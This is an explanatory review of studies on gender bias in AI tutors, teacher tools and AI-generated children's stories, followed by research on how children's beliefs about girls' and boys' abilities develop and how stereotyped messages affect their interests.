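The most detailed recent test, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), covers whole conversations. Five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, taught maths, physics and chemistry to a language model instructed to act as a struggling, unmotivated student. Each tutor's instructions described the student as female in one conversation and male in another about the same question, while the student's own instructions stayed the same.

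Another model scored each of the tutor's turns on whether the tutor addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with something to do and softened its corrections. Three researchers scored 180 turns independently, and the model's scores largely matched theirs.

Zhao and colleagues expressed each gap on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no overall difference, and counted anything beyond 0.10 as meaningful. The size of the gender gap averages about 0.08 across all tutors and subjects, and about 0.12 for first language. Random variation inflates both figures because they ignore the direction of each gap, so positive and negative differences don't cancel out.

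There were 75 comparisons between girls and boys, covering five tutors, three subjects and five measures. Ten showed a statistically significant gap, none of them for the DeepSeek tutor. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the gaps are probably real, but these results alone don't show which ones.

The results showed no sign that tutors are consistently gentler with girls. Four of the ten reliable gaps concerned softened corrections, and they split evenly between the two directions. Another four concerned how often tutors addressed mistakes. All four went in the same direction, as did 12 of the 15 comparisons on that measure. The order of the researchers' labels suggests that tutors addressed girls' mistakes less often than boys'.

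If that is right, it may be the most worrying result in this group of studies, because a girl whose tutor passes over her mistakes learns less. Three of the four gaps were in physics, a subject strongly stereotyped as male, and GPT-5 mini produced one of them. Its gap of −0.26 means that, when the researchers ranked the differences by size, those in the boys' favour made up about 63% of the sum of the ranks. GPT-5 mini also broke physics problems into steps less often for girls, though it gave away fewer answers to them.

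The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. GPT-5 mini handled only 150 physics questions and showed no reliable gender gap in maths or chemistry. The simulated student may differ from a real 14-year-old in the mistakes it makes and in how it reacts when a tutor ignores them.

One tutor was a version of the Qwen model with extra training in how to teach. Its average gender gap was smaller than ordinary Qwen's in chemistry (0.04 versus 0.11) and physics (0.14 versus 0.19), but larger in maths (0.10 versus 0.06). A specialised tutor therefore does not guarantee equal treatment.

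### Products sold to schools

Most of these tests used bare models, whereas schools buy products built around them. The developer of a product writes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user types anything, and decides what information about each pupil the model receives. A product may therefore treat girls and boys more equally than the model alone would, or less equally if it passes on names and genders from the school's records. The Hechinger Report notes that few teachers would type in a pupil's race or background, but that learning platforms already hold a lot of such information.

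In the best-known test of actual products, Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated the category "Moderate Risk". Its testers asked Google's Gemini and MagicSchool how to deal with, for example, a disruptive pupil, and changed only the pupil's name. Education Week (2025) reports that the suggestions differed with the gender the name implied. The main finding, however, was about race. According to Route Fifty's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the tools recommended harsher measures for names associated with Black students, and the companies said they could not replicate the results.

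Common Sense Media (2026) later assessed the version of Gemini for schools. It warned that the tool can produce lesson plans with subtle biases and images that reinforce stereotypes, and that teachers need to review both carefully. The assessment doesn't give a rate that can be compared with the studies of bare models.

MagicSchool says it uses expert review and automated tests to check its outputs for unfair patterns. Outsiders would need the test results to judge how well this works. No published study seems to have submitted the same essays to a current school product under girls' and boys' names, although that would be fairly easy to do.

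### When adapting to a student is good teaching

Good teachers routinely treat pupils differently, and Tan and colleagues write that adapting to students may be preferable to ignoring who they are. They ask developers to state their approach explicitly so that teachers can judge it.

A useful test is whether information about a student improves the model's guess about what that student needs, once the model has seen the work. Knowing that a pupil is still learning English can pass this test, because it may explain an error and affect which words the comment should use. Even then, the models in Tan and colleagues' study focused too much on correcting grammar, at the expense of comments on the argument. Knowing a student's gender almost never passes the test when the work is an essay. Even if girls write better than boys on average, that helps to predict the quality of an essay only before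 the model has read it.

Sparks describes a fifth-grade teacher, Katrina Sacurom, who adapts feedback without mentioning who the pupil is. Sacurom might tell her AI writing coach that a pupil usually writes one to three sentences and should now aim for four or five. A pupil can also ask for an adaptation, such as gentler comments or examples about football. In both cases the model responds to something true of that child.

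Weissburg and colleagues give the best argument for tailoring examples to pupils. Students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with a teacher they can relate to, and examples that reflect a pupil's life might have some of the same benefit. But a chatbot that writes "girls like us" has no experience of being a girl to share. Such feedback also rests on the assumption that a girl wants to write about girls, when her assignment may be to persuade her principal with evidence.

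It can help to imagine telling the student the reason for the difference. A teacher could happily say, "I said less about evidence because you already cite three good sources," but not "because you're a girl."

### Whether warmer feedback helps

The one difference both essay studies found is that girls got warmer feedback than boys, which isn't obviously bad for girls. Larry Berger, who runs the education company Amplify, told Sparks that children who share their writing are also asking whether they are good at it. A cold list of faults can discourage them. According to The Hechinger Report, Tan described the feedback that models give when told nothing about the student as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. The girls' feedback may be an improvement on that, and boys may be missing encouragement they need just as much.

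Praise is a problem if it replaces criticism. A girl who reads that her opinion is wonderful, but not that her second paragraph lacks evidence, will probably repeat the mistake. Human teachers sometimes soften criticism in the same way for some groups of pupils, and the pupils may never know what they missed. But a difference of about one word in 100 is unlikely to determine how well anyone learns to write. It would matter more if it occurred in every assignment for years, or if the missing words were usually the specific request that the essay needed.

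A chatbot's feedback can be both warm and demanding, as in "I love how confident this is, and a figure from the article would make it much harder to dismiss." Models can clearly sound kind. In *Educators’ Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people with teaching experience compared human and AI tutors on primary-school maths problems without knowing which was which, and the AI tutors' biggest advantage was in empathy.

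The effect of warmer feedback on learning is less clear. Tan and colleagues cite early studies in which AI feedback improved students' motivation and their effort in revising, but those studies did not compare the girls' and boys' versions. Researchers could do so by randomly giving pupils one version or the other, regardless of gender, and having teachers grade the second drafts without knowing which version each pupil received.

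## Tests of stories written for children

A chatbot has much more freedom when it writes a bedtime story than when it comments on an essay. If a parent mentions only the child's gender, the model has to invent the hero, the setting and the adventure from that alone. Some researchers have asked for stories for a daughter and for a son and compared the wording. Others have left gender out of the request and counted the male and female characters.

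### Stories for a daughter and for a son

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, ran the largest comparison. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each request named the storyteller (such as a mother, an uncle or a nanny), the family's country of origin and the child's gender. With 12 storytellers, 35 countries and five stories per combination, they planned 67,200 stories and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed attempts. By their standard of fairness, changing the child's gender shouldn't systematically narrow what the characters can do or be when the request doesn't mention the child's interests.

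The researchers compared the stories by counting words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure gendered language. Agency words express drive, independence and achievement, which stereotypes assign to males. Communion words express warmth, care and cooperation, which stereotypes assign to females. Other dictionaries cover narrower traits.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Relative change for sons | Change in a 150-word story |
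|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | +0.41 words |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | −0.50 |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | −0.82 |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | +0.47 |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | +0.41 |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% | +0.08 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | −0.03 |

Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but that result deserves little weight. The career dictionary has only eight entries, and the researchers found 320 matches in the whole collection, about one per 200 stories. Words for bad behaviour were 19% more frequent in sons' stories, perhaps because those stories have more villains.

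Across all models combined, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for each of the 35 countries and each of the 12 storytellers. Overall, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons. All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher ratio for sons, although the difference for Mistral 7B was small enough to be chance. The largest difference, about 49%, was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models tested.

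Models with similar overall shifts differed in which words changed. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for both. Muthukumarana and colleagues didn't request stories for a child of unstated gender, so their results can't show whether Gemma used more agency words for sons than it otherwise would, or fewer for daughters.

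### Less than one word per story

The percentages sound larger than the differences a family would hear. For agency words in a story of 150 words, the calculation is:

(34.88 − 32.14) ÷ 1,000 × 150 = 0.41 words

A daughter's story would contain 4.8 agency words on average and a son's 5.2. A listener could not detect this difference by hearing one story of each kind. If the counts varied only by chance around these averages, the son's story would have more agency words in about 49% of pairs and the daughter's in about 39%, with a tie in the rest. With one such story every night for a year, a son would hear about 150 more agency words than a daughter and about 180 fewer communion words. Studies of children would be needed to show whether differences of this size affect how children think.

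The choice of model has a much larger effect on the use of agency words than the child's gender does. In stories for daughters, the rate ranged from 16.9 per 1,000 words with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 45.6 with Gemma 3 12B. That difference is about ten times the average gap between sons and daughters, so a girl whose parents use Gemma almost certainly hears more agency words than a boy whose parents use GPT-OSS.

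Counting words is also a crude way to measure a story. A girl could climb down a well, mend the pump and save her village without the story using one word from the agency dictionary. The counts cover every character, so an assertive word in a son's story may describe another character, such as a wolf.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also tested whether the word counts matched what readers perceive. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son, and rated which story put more emphasis on initiative, warmth, problem-solving, work and family. The raters agreed with one another fairly well. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the differences in word counts, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and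 the last three could be due to chance.

The communion result therefore probably reflects a difference readers can notice, which is that stories for daughters are a little warmer. That fits the warmer essay comments that Tan and colleagues and Du and colleagues found for girls. The agency result is solid evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but there is little evidence that heroes in sons' stories do more. The researchers don't report which stories the raters found more assertive on average, which would have been the most useful number. The raters were all young Sri Lankan adults with engineering backgrounds, and children may notice different things.

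A language model that the researchers call GPT Astra-6 rated the same 50 pairs and agreed only weakly with the human raters. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use one language model to judge the bias of another.

### Changing the model's internal record of gender

A model converts each word of a request into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before it starts to write. In a small Llama model, Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from these numbers whether the request was for a son or a daughter with at least 99.7% accuracy. They then tested whether this information controls the story. They replaced the numbers at the last position of a request for a son with those from the matching request for a daughter while the model processed it, and vice versa. For comparison, they also made random changes of the same size.

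They tried this at three depths in the network, in both directions, for agency and for communion. Across these 12 comparisons, the swap never changed the stories reliably more than the random change did.

The gender in the request must still affect the stories, since nothing else differs between the matched requests. The most likely explanation for the null result is that the researchers changed only one position, so the model could still use its numbers for the earlier words, including the word that stated the child's gender. The experiment suggests that developers can't turn off the stereotype with one simple change at that position, at least in this model.

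### Looks, flowers and dragons

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) looked at the main character instead of the whole text. They collected 5,531 bedtime stories that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral wrote for "my daughter", "my son" or "my child". In most requests, the parent also stated a nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the main character's traits in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest.

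Physical traits, which cover appearance and a few other things such as a soft voice, were 55% more common when the story was for a girl. They made up about 13% of all traits in the collection, so if the shares for boys and girls were equally far from that average, they would be roughly 10% for boys and 15% for girls. This gives more reason for concern than a difference of half an agency word, because it affects what the story presents as worth mentioning about its hero.

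The trait words most typical of daughters' stories included "hair", "gentle" and "imaginative", while those for sons included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". In the full text, "flower" and "garden" were typical for daughters and "wisdom" and "dragon" for sons. These are tendencies, and many boys' stories also mention flowers. The correlation between "flower" and a request for a daughter was only 0.15, and between "dragon" and a request for a son 0.08. It was 0.87 between "desert" and a Middle Eastern parent, so the models stereotyped ethnicity much more heavily than gender.

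Rooein and colleagues also requested stories for "my child", which gives some idea of whom the models treat as the default. About 8% of stories for daughters had a wealthy setting, compared with 3% of those for sons and 3% of those for a "child", so in this respect the models treated a "child" like a son. The difference for daughters is probably due to princesses, as "princess" was the word most typical of GPT-4o's stories for them. But magical places appeared in 20% of stories for daughters, 15% of those for sons and 18% of those for a "child", which puts a "child" about halfway between the two. These figures may not be fully reliable, because the same table gives identical percentages for fathers and for Hindu families, presumably through a copying error.

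The researchers also trained a program to guess from the text whether a story was for a daughter, a son or a child. After they removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child", the program was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always guessing the most common answer. That may overstate how different the stories are, since names such as Lily apparently stayed in the text and make the answer easier to guess.

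### Talking animals

A child who asks for a story about a bear gives no hint of the bear's gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the start of such a story, in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as the river, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 23,800 completions using seven animals and four destinations. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results closely matched their own labels for 200 stories.

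The animal was neutral or had no pronoun in 57% of completions, male in 41% and female in 2%. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. Just over half of the female characters were cats.

| Who wrote the completion | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
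| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.1 made many more of its animals male than the older GPT-4o did, so newer models are not necessarily more balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female characters and was the only model to make every animal female at least once.

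The human figures come from an earlier study by Walsh with The Pudding (2025), an online data journalism magazine, which gave about 1,300 people nearly the same opening. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but people saw only the river version. In the river stories alone, the models were about five times less likely to do so. They also wrote fewer male animals than people did. Among the animals with a gender, 92% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of people's, because the models used "it" in place of most females and some males.

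The same project examined 300 popular children's books. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), most of the 13 most common animals in the books were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. The books are also unbalanced, but a child who read stories like the models' completions instead would miss most of the female cats and birds. In the survey, every animal was more often male than female, but the respondents were mainly followers of The Pudding and may not write like parents or authors.

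Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to prefer neutral wording to avoid bias, which would mean the training overcorrected. They can't check this from outside the companies, and part of the result has simpler explanations. English speakers often call a bird "it", and a three-sentence story needs few pronouns. The researchers made the point about pronouns when discussing the human answers, in a passage that the magazine Seattle's Child quotes.

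The results differ for longer stories. For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 simple children's stories from five models, without specifying an animal. They excluded only 127 for containing no gendered words. When the request named no character traits, male words made up 69% to 73% of the gendered words for four of the models, including 72% for GPT-4o. The split was nearly even for the smallest model. Females are therefore a minority in ordinary AI stories too, but the 2% figure applies to short completions about animals and shouldn't be generalized to everything a chatbot writes for children.

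Masoudian and colleagues also asked for stories that featured particular traits. The share of male characters in GPT-4o's stories fell to about 61% when the request included one stereotypically feminine trait, such as empathy, and rose to about 76% with one stereotypically masculine trait, such as assertiveness. A request for a story about caring thus produces more female characters, but it does so by following the stereotype that caring is feminine.

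### Why short bias tests are a poor guide to stories

Developers often measure bias with much shorter tests. One kind of test gives the model a fragment such as "nurse is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next, much as Hafner and colleagues tested sentence completions. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether such a test predicts a model's bias when it writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse.

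They used 40 jobs, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men, with at least 30 stories per job from each model. One of their measures was:

skew = average over all jobs of (share of stories about males − share about females)

The skew can be 0 even if every nurse is a woman and every engineer a man, as long as males and females balance out overall. A second measure therefore showed how far each job was from an even split, and a third showed how often the gender matched the job's stereotype.

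Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by the short test and again by the stories. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.57 for skew, 0.36 for stereotype and −0.07 for distance from an even split. The average correlation with the short test was 0.12 across the stories and two other longer tasks, which were writing profiles of imaginary customers and writing exercises for learners of English. The longer tasks also correlated weakly with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

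Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a correlation across seven has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The models, versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, are also old. Still, anyone who uses a short test in place of stories needs evidence that it is a valid substitute, and Lum and colleagues found none. They note that Google and Anthropic have both described better scores on a standard question-and-answer test of bias as an improvement over earlier models, but such scores give parents little information about bias in bedtime stories.

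Two tests can give different impressions of the same developer's models even when both use stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals in Finkley and colleagues' test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the largest difference between stories for daughters and for sons in Muthukumarana and colleagues' test. Both the model versions and the tasks differed. A model can have a higher share of female characters than its rivals and still write a gentler story when it knows the listener is a girl.

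## What children believe about girls' and boys' abilities at different ages

A child who gets a stereotyped answer from a chatbot usually already has opinions about what girls and boys are good at. The same answer could teach one child a new stereotype and repeat a familiar one to another, so it matters what children of each age believe about each subject.

The best evidence is a meta-analysis by Miller, Lauer and colleagues (2024), *The Development of Children's Gender Stereotypes About STEM and Verbal Abilities*. It pools the results of 98 studies of 145,204 children aged 4 to 17 in 33 countries, with data from 1977 to 2020. Most of the studies asked children directly, with questions such as "Are girls or boys better at mathematics?"

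The studies used different answer scales, so Miller and colleagues converted every result to a score between −1 and +1. For a five-point scale on which 3 means "equally good" and 5 means that the stereotypically favoured gender is "much better", the conversion is:

score = (average answer − 3) ÷ 2

They also expressed the averages in standard deviations, which show how far the average answer is from neutral relative to how much children's answers vary.

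| Subject | Gender favoured | Score | Standard deviations from neutral | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, engineering and physics | Boys | 0.25 | 0.51 | 3.50 |
| Reading and writing | Girls | 0.19 | 0.46 | 3.38 |
| Mathematics | Boys | 0.06 | 0.11 | 3.12 |

The belief that boys are better at maths is therefore much weaker than commonly assumed, while the belief that girls are better at reading and writing is about as strong as the belief that boys are better at computing. Within science, children thought boys were better at physics but girls were better at biology.

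Even where the average stereotype is stronger, many children don't hold it. Across all STEM subjects, 52% of answers were neutral, 30% favoured boys and 19% favoured girls. For reading and writing, 52% favoured girls, 36% were neutral and 12% favoured boys. The average STEM score was 0.28 in Germany and 0.18 in the UK but only 0.02 in the United States, which supplied about half of the results. The overall average may therefore understate how strongly British and German children hold the STEM stereotype.

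### Why young children's answers are hard to interpret

Young children tend to say that their own gender is better at nearly everything. A six-year-old boy who says boys are better at maths may have picked up a stereotype, or he may just be siding with boys. A simple model separates the two for STEM subjects, where positive scores favour boys:

boys' score = stereotype + favouritism

girls' score = stereotype − favouritism

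Suppose the stereotype that boys are better adds 0.10 to every child's score, while favouritism towards their own gender adds 0.20 to boys' scores and subtracts 0.20 from girls'. Boys will score 0.30 and girls −0.10, so a researcher who asked only girls would conclude that children think girls are better. If favouritism faded to zero, both groups would score 0.10, although nobody's stereotype had changed.

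Miller and colleagues measured favouritism directly by comparing children's answers about different subjects. A boy who says boys are better at both maths and reading favours his own gender, while one who says boys are better at maths and girls at reading expresses the traditional stereotypes. Favouritism was about equal in girls and boys at six. It then fell steeply in boys until about 13 but stayed stable in girls, so the simple model, which assumes equal favouritism in both genders, fits only the youngest children.

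Girls at first said girls were better at STEM, but their answers shifted steadily towards boys, and between the ages of 10 and 12 they began to say boys were better. Since girls' favouritism towards their own gender didn't fade, Miller and colleagues attribute the change to stereotypes the girls had picked up from their culture. Boys' belief that they were better at STEM weakened until 13, as their favouritism declined, and then grew again. By 16, girls and boys gave nearly the same, traditional answers.

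Boys at first rated boys as better at reading and writing, then switched to rating girls as better between the ages of 8 and 10. The average across both genders clearly favoured girls from the age of 8, so the evidence doesn't show that six-year-olds generally hold this stereotype.

Computing and engineering are the main exception to young children's favouritism towards their own gender. A press release from the American Institutes for Research (2024), where Miller works, is titled *By Age Six, Children Think Boys Are Better Than Girls at Computing and Engineering*. That is true when girls' and boys' answers are averaged, but boys account for most of the difference. Six-year-old girls favoured boys only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. More notably, they didn't favour girls, although they did in maths.

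There is also less evidence on six-year-olds than the size of the meta-analysis suggests, because only about 14% of its results came from children under nine. Young children may not know what an engineer is. In a survey of 504 American primary pupils that Miller and colleagues cite, 78% thought engineers repair cars and only 32% thought they design things. Some six-year-olds who say boys make better engineers are probably thinking of mechanics.

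### "Really, really smart"

The meta-analysis left out beliefs about general intelligence. The best-known paper on these beliefs is *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017), by the psychologists Bian, Leslie and Cimpian. They looked for the brilliance stereotype, the belief that exceptional intelligence is more typical of males, in four studies with 400 American children in total.

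The first study included 96 children aged five, six and seven. In one task, the children heard a story about someone "really, really smart", with no hint of the person's gender, and guessed which of two men and two women it was about. In another, they saw pairs of adults and picked the "really, really smart" one. In the third, a puzzle, they matched objects and traits, including "smart", to pictures of men and women. The researchers calculated how often each child linked being smart with their own gender. The second study repeated the approach with 144 children and added pictures of girls and boys.

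At five, boys and girls both chose their own gender about 70% of the time. At six, boys still did so about 65% of the time, but girls only about 48%. The result was similar at seven. On average, the six-year-old girls had stopped favouring their own gender, but 48% is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so it doesn't show that they thought boys were smarter, as popular accounts often say.

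When Bian and colleagues asked which child gets the best grades, older girls still tended to pick girls, and their answers about grades were unrelated to their answers about who is smart. The change in girls' views of who is smart therefore wasn't due to a low opinion of girls' schoolwork. This suggests that telling a girl she gets good marks may do little to convince her that girls can be brilliant.

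The other two studies measured children's interest in games. In the third, 64 children aged six and seven heard about two unfamiliar games, one for children who are "really, really smart" and one for children who "try really, really hard", and were asked how much they wanted to play them. Girls were less interested than boys in the "smart" game, but about equally interested in the other. Children who less often linked brilliance with their own gender also tended to be less interested in the "smart" game, and this statistically accounted for part of the gap between girls and boys. The fourth study offered only the "smart" game to 96 children aged five and six. Five-year-old girls and boys were equally interested, but six-year-old girls were less interested than six-year-old boys.

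The research is persuasive because children's beliefs and interests change at the same age, but the groups were small. The first study had 16 girls and 16 boys of each age, and the second had 24 of each. All the children came from one part of the American Midwest.

### Tests in Japan

Okanda, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children*, repeated the story and picture tasks with children aged four to seven. They expected the stereotype to appear earlier in Japan, where the gap between women's and men's positions in society is wider than in the United States. They recruited 240 children for their first two studies and 400 more for a third. Parents read the questions aloud at home.

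The American result did not replicate with photographs. Girls of every age linked being smart with their own gender more often than boys did, by 19 to 29 percentage points in the combined data. Seven-year-old boys picked males less often than they would have by guessing.

With black-and-white stick figures, a pattern closer to the American one appeared, but at age seven, a year later than in the American study. In the first group, seven-year-old boys chose their own gender 25 points more often than girls did. In the second group, the gap was about 8 points and could have been chance. When Okanda and colleagues combined the groups, they again found the stereotype among seven-year-olds. As in the American study, seven-year-old girls in the first group were close to neutral rather than convinced that males are smarter.

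Okanda and colleagues had expected the photographs to produce stronger stereotypes because they contain more cues, such as hair and clothes. Ethnicity may be part of the reason they didn't. Shu and colleagues found that children in mainland China and the United States linked brilliance with men when the pictures showed White people but with women when they showed Asian people. The photographs in Okanda's study showed Japanese people, while the stick figures had no obvious ethnicity. Since the stereotype appeared with one set of pictures but not the other, the general claim that "children think men are smarter" makes the belief sound more settled than it is.

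### Older children and their parents in Singapore

Zhao, Setoh and colleagues (2022), in *The acquisition of the gender-brilliance stereotype*, studied 342 Chinese Singaporean children aged 8 to 12. They used an Implicit Association Test, which infers mental associations from reaction times rather than stated opinions. The child presses one of two keys to sort photographs of men and women, brilliance words such as "genius", and other words such as "creative". Men share a key with the brilliance words in one half of the test, and women do in the other.

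D = (average time when women share the brilliance key − average time when men do) ÷ spread of response times

A positive D means the child sorted faster when men and brilliance shared a key. The average was 0.16, with 0.19 for boys and 0.13 for girls, and it rose by about 0.04 with each year of age. From this trend, the researchers estimated that a 13-year-old would score 0.27, close to the 0.25 they measured in adults. Whether the photographs showed Chinese or White people made no difference. This seems to conflict with the study by Shu and colleagues, but children in the Singapore test had to sort the faces by gender, which may have led them to ignore ethnicity.

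In the same study, 168 of the children had a parent who also took the test. Among eight-year-olds, children whose parents scored one standard deviation higher scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on average. The estimated link had disappeared by age 13. It weakened with age in boys but not in girls.

Okanda and colleagues found no link between parents' and children's views in Japan, but they used a questionnaire that asked parents about gender roles, such as whether a husband should make the important decisions. A parent can reject such roles and still think of geniuses as men, so the Singapore study is the better test of whether parents and children share this stereotype.

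### How stable the beliefs are

Nearly all of this research compares children of different ages at one time. Tang, Meltzoff and colleagues (2024) instead followed the same children in *Longitudinal Stability and Change Across a Year in Children's Gender Stereotypes*. They surveyed 803 pupils aged 7 to 15 in Rhode Island in January 2019, then 581 of them in May and 499 in November. The pupils rated from 1 to 6 how good most boys and most girls are at four subjects. Subtracting the rating for girls from the rating for boys gives a score between −5 and +5.

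| Subject | Average in January | Average in November | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.36 | −0.41 | 0.31 |
| Science | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Computing | +0.36 | +0.32 | 0.17 |
| Engineering | +0.77 | +0.66 | 0.22 |

On average, these pupils thought girls were better at maths and science and boys at computing and engineering, and the averages barely changed between January and November. Individual children's answers were not stable, however. Their January answers predicted only 3% to 10% of the variation in their November answers (the square of the correlation between the two).

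Some children may have changed their minds, but much of the change in scores is probably noise, since each score is the difference between two quick ratings. Either way, one survey answer is a poor guide to what a particular child believes, so a study of whether chatbots change children's beliefs would need many children or several questions per subject.

Most of the clear changes were among younger pupils. Girls in grades 2 to 5, roughly ages 7 to 11, became more convinced that girls are good at maths, and girls in grades 2 to 6 became more convinced that girls are good at computing. Beliefs about engineering didn't change reliably in any group.

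Tang and colleagues suggest that children revise their beliefs when they see classmates doing a subject. The pupils had frequent maths and science lessons, and the younger ones usually had coding once a week, but they rarely did engineering. This pattern fits the results, although the researchers did not randomly assign children to lessons. The district belonged to a state programme to promote STEM, so its pupils may have seen more girls coding than most children do.

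### What these methods cannot show about causes

When 16-year-olds give more traditional answers than 6-year-olds, the difference probably comes from age rather than the decade they grew up in, because Miller and colleagues found that year of birth made little difference. But surveys of this kind can't show what causes the change, since television, teachers, older pupils' course choices and cognitive maturity all change over the same years.

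The direction of influence is also uncertain. A girl who believes boys are better at physics may conclude that she is bad at it, which would be internalisation. But a boy who does well in physics may conclude from his own ability that boys are good at it, in which case his ability self-concept came before the stereotype. A survey taken at one time would find the same correlation either way. This uncertainty also applies to Bian and colleagues' games. They experimentally varied the description of the game, but measured the children's beliefs about brilliance without varying them.

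The link with parents has a similar problem, because parents and children share genes, watch the same films and live in the same neighbourhoods. Zhao, Setoh and colleagues argue against a genetic explanation because the link was stronger when the parent was the child's main carer, who is no more closely related to the child than the other parent. The argument is reasonable, but the difference was mainly in girls, and main carers also share more of a child's surroundings. The researchers say their design can't establish that parents cause the stereotype.

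Implicit association tests also measure only relative associations, so a child could score above zero by linking women with "creative" rather than men with "genius". The Singapore team addressed this by testing adults with "happy" in place of "creative", and the results hardly changed. But tests about maths usually contrast it with language, and Miller and colleagues warn that an apparent link between boys and maths may be a link between girls and reading.

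Scores also depend on the order of the test. In Singapore, children who started with men and brilliance on the same key scored 0.36 higher than those who started with the opposite pairing. The overall average was 0.16, so the two groups averaged roughly 0.34 and −0.02 respectively. Balancing the orders makes the group average more trustworthy, but an individual child's score still depends heavily on which pairing came first. A fast response also doesn't prove that a child agrees with a stereotype, since the child may know it well and still reject it.

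### Where a chatbot's stereotypes matter most

Computing and engineering are an obvious concern because children hold strong stereotypes about them, and chatbots' career suggestions differ by gender in the same direction. Chatbots could still influence what children believe, because young girls are close to neutral about these subjects and few children see anyone their own age doing engineering. Children therefore have little first-hand experience to weigh against a chatbot's account of what engineers do and who becomes one.

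Many children, especially in the United States, think girls are at least as good at maths as boys. A chatbot that implied that boys are better would often be introducing a stereotype the child didn't already hold, though the child would have years of maths lessons as evidence against it.

Boys' reading and writing deserve more attention than they usually get. In the American Institutes for Research press release, Miller calls for more work on girls in computing and engineering, particularly in early childhood. The meta-analysis supports that and a similar effort for boys in reading, since the stereotype about reading is nearly as strong. A chatbot that offers a boy shorter and easier books may do the most harm between ages 8 and 10, when boys are coming to believe that girls are better readers.

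The years from about 8 to 13 seem most important for children who use chatbots themselves. During those years, chatbot use rises quickly and girls' views of STEM shift towards favouring boys. The brilliance stereotype also grew stronger over those years in Singapore. Younger children are more likely to meet a chatbot's stereotypes in stories their parents request. However, a single message may not have the most influence at the ages when beliefs change most, and only experiments that give children such messages can settle that.

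Teenagers' beliefs about ability are more traditional than younger children's, so a stereotyped answer is less likely to be new to them. It may still harm them more, because they are choosing courses. If a chatbot never suggests engineering to a 15-year-old girl, she may drop physics without changing her mind about whether girls can do it.

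## Whether stereotyped messages change children's interest, confidence and self-esteem

One sentence about what girls or boys are like can change how much a child wants to try an unfamiliar activity, at least for a few minutes. Researchers have shown this by telling children a stereotype they couldn't have heard before and measuring what they did next. There is less evidence on confidence, and the evidence on self-esteem is mostly correlational.

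### "Girls are less interested in this"

*Gender stereotypes about interests start early and cause gender disparities* (Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan, 2021) reports the most direct experiments. A researcher showed 50 eight-year-old girls two closed folders, one with a triangle on the cover and one with a rectangle, each representing an activity. The researcher said that girls were "much less interested" than boys in one activity and equally interested in the other, with the descriptions assigned at random. She or he also said that girls and boys did equally well at both, to separate the effect of the claim about interest from any belief about ability.

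Both folders held similar genetics puzzles about monsters or aliens. The girls rated their interest in the stereotyped activity 1.10 standard deviations lower, a large difference, and only 20% chose to take it home.

The team then repeated the experiment over video calls with 122 girls and boys aged eight and nine, using two computer science activities. Girls were again less interested in the stereotyped activity, by 0.69 standard deviations, and 35% took it home. Boys rated the two activities the same and split evenly in which one they took home. Girls' and boys' interest differed reliably for the stereotyped activity but not for the one described neutrally. The difference in what they took home was weaker and could have been due to chance.

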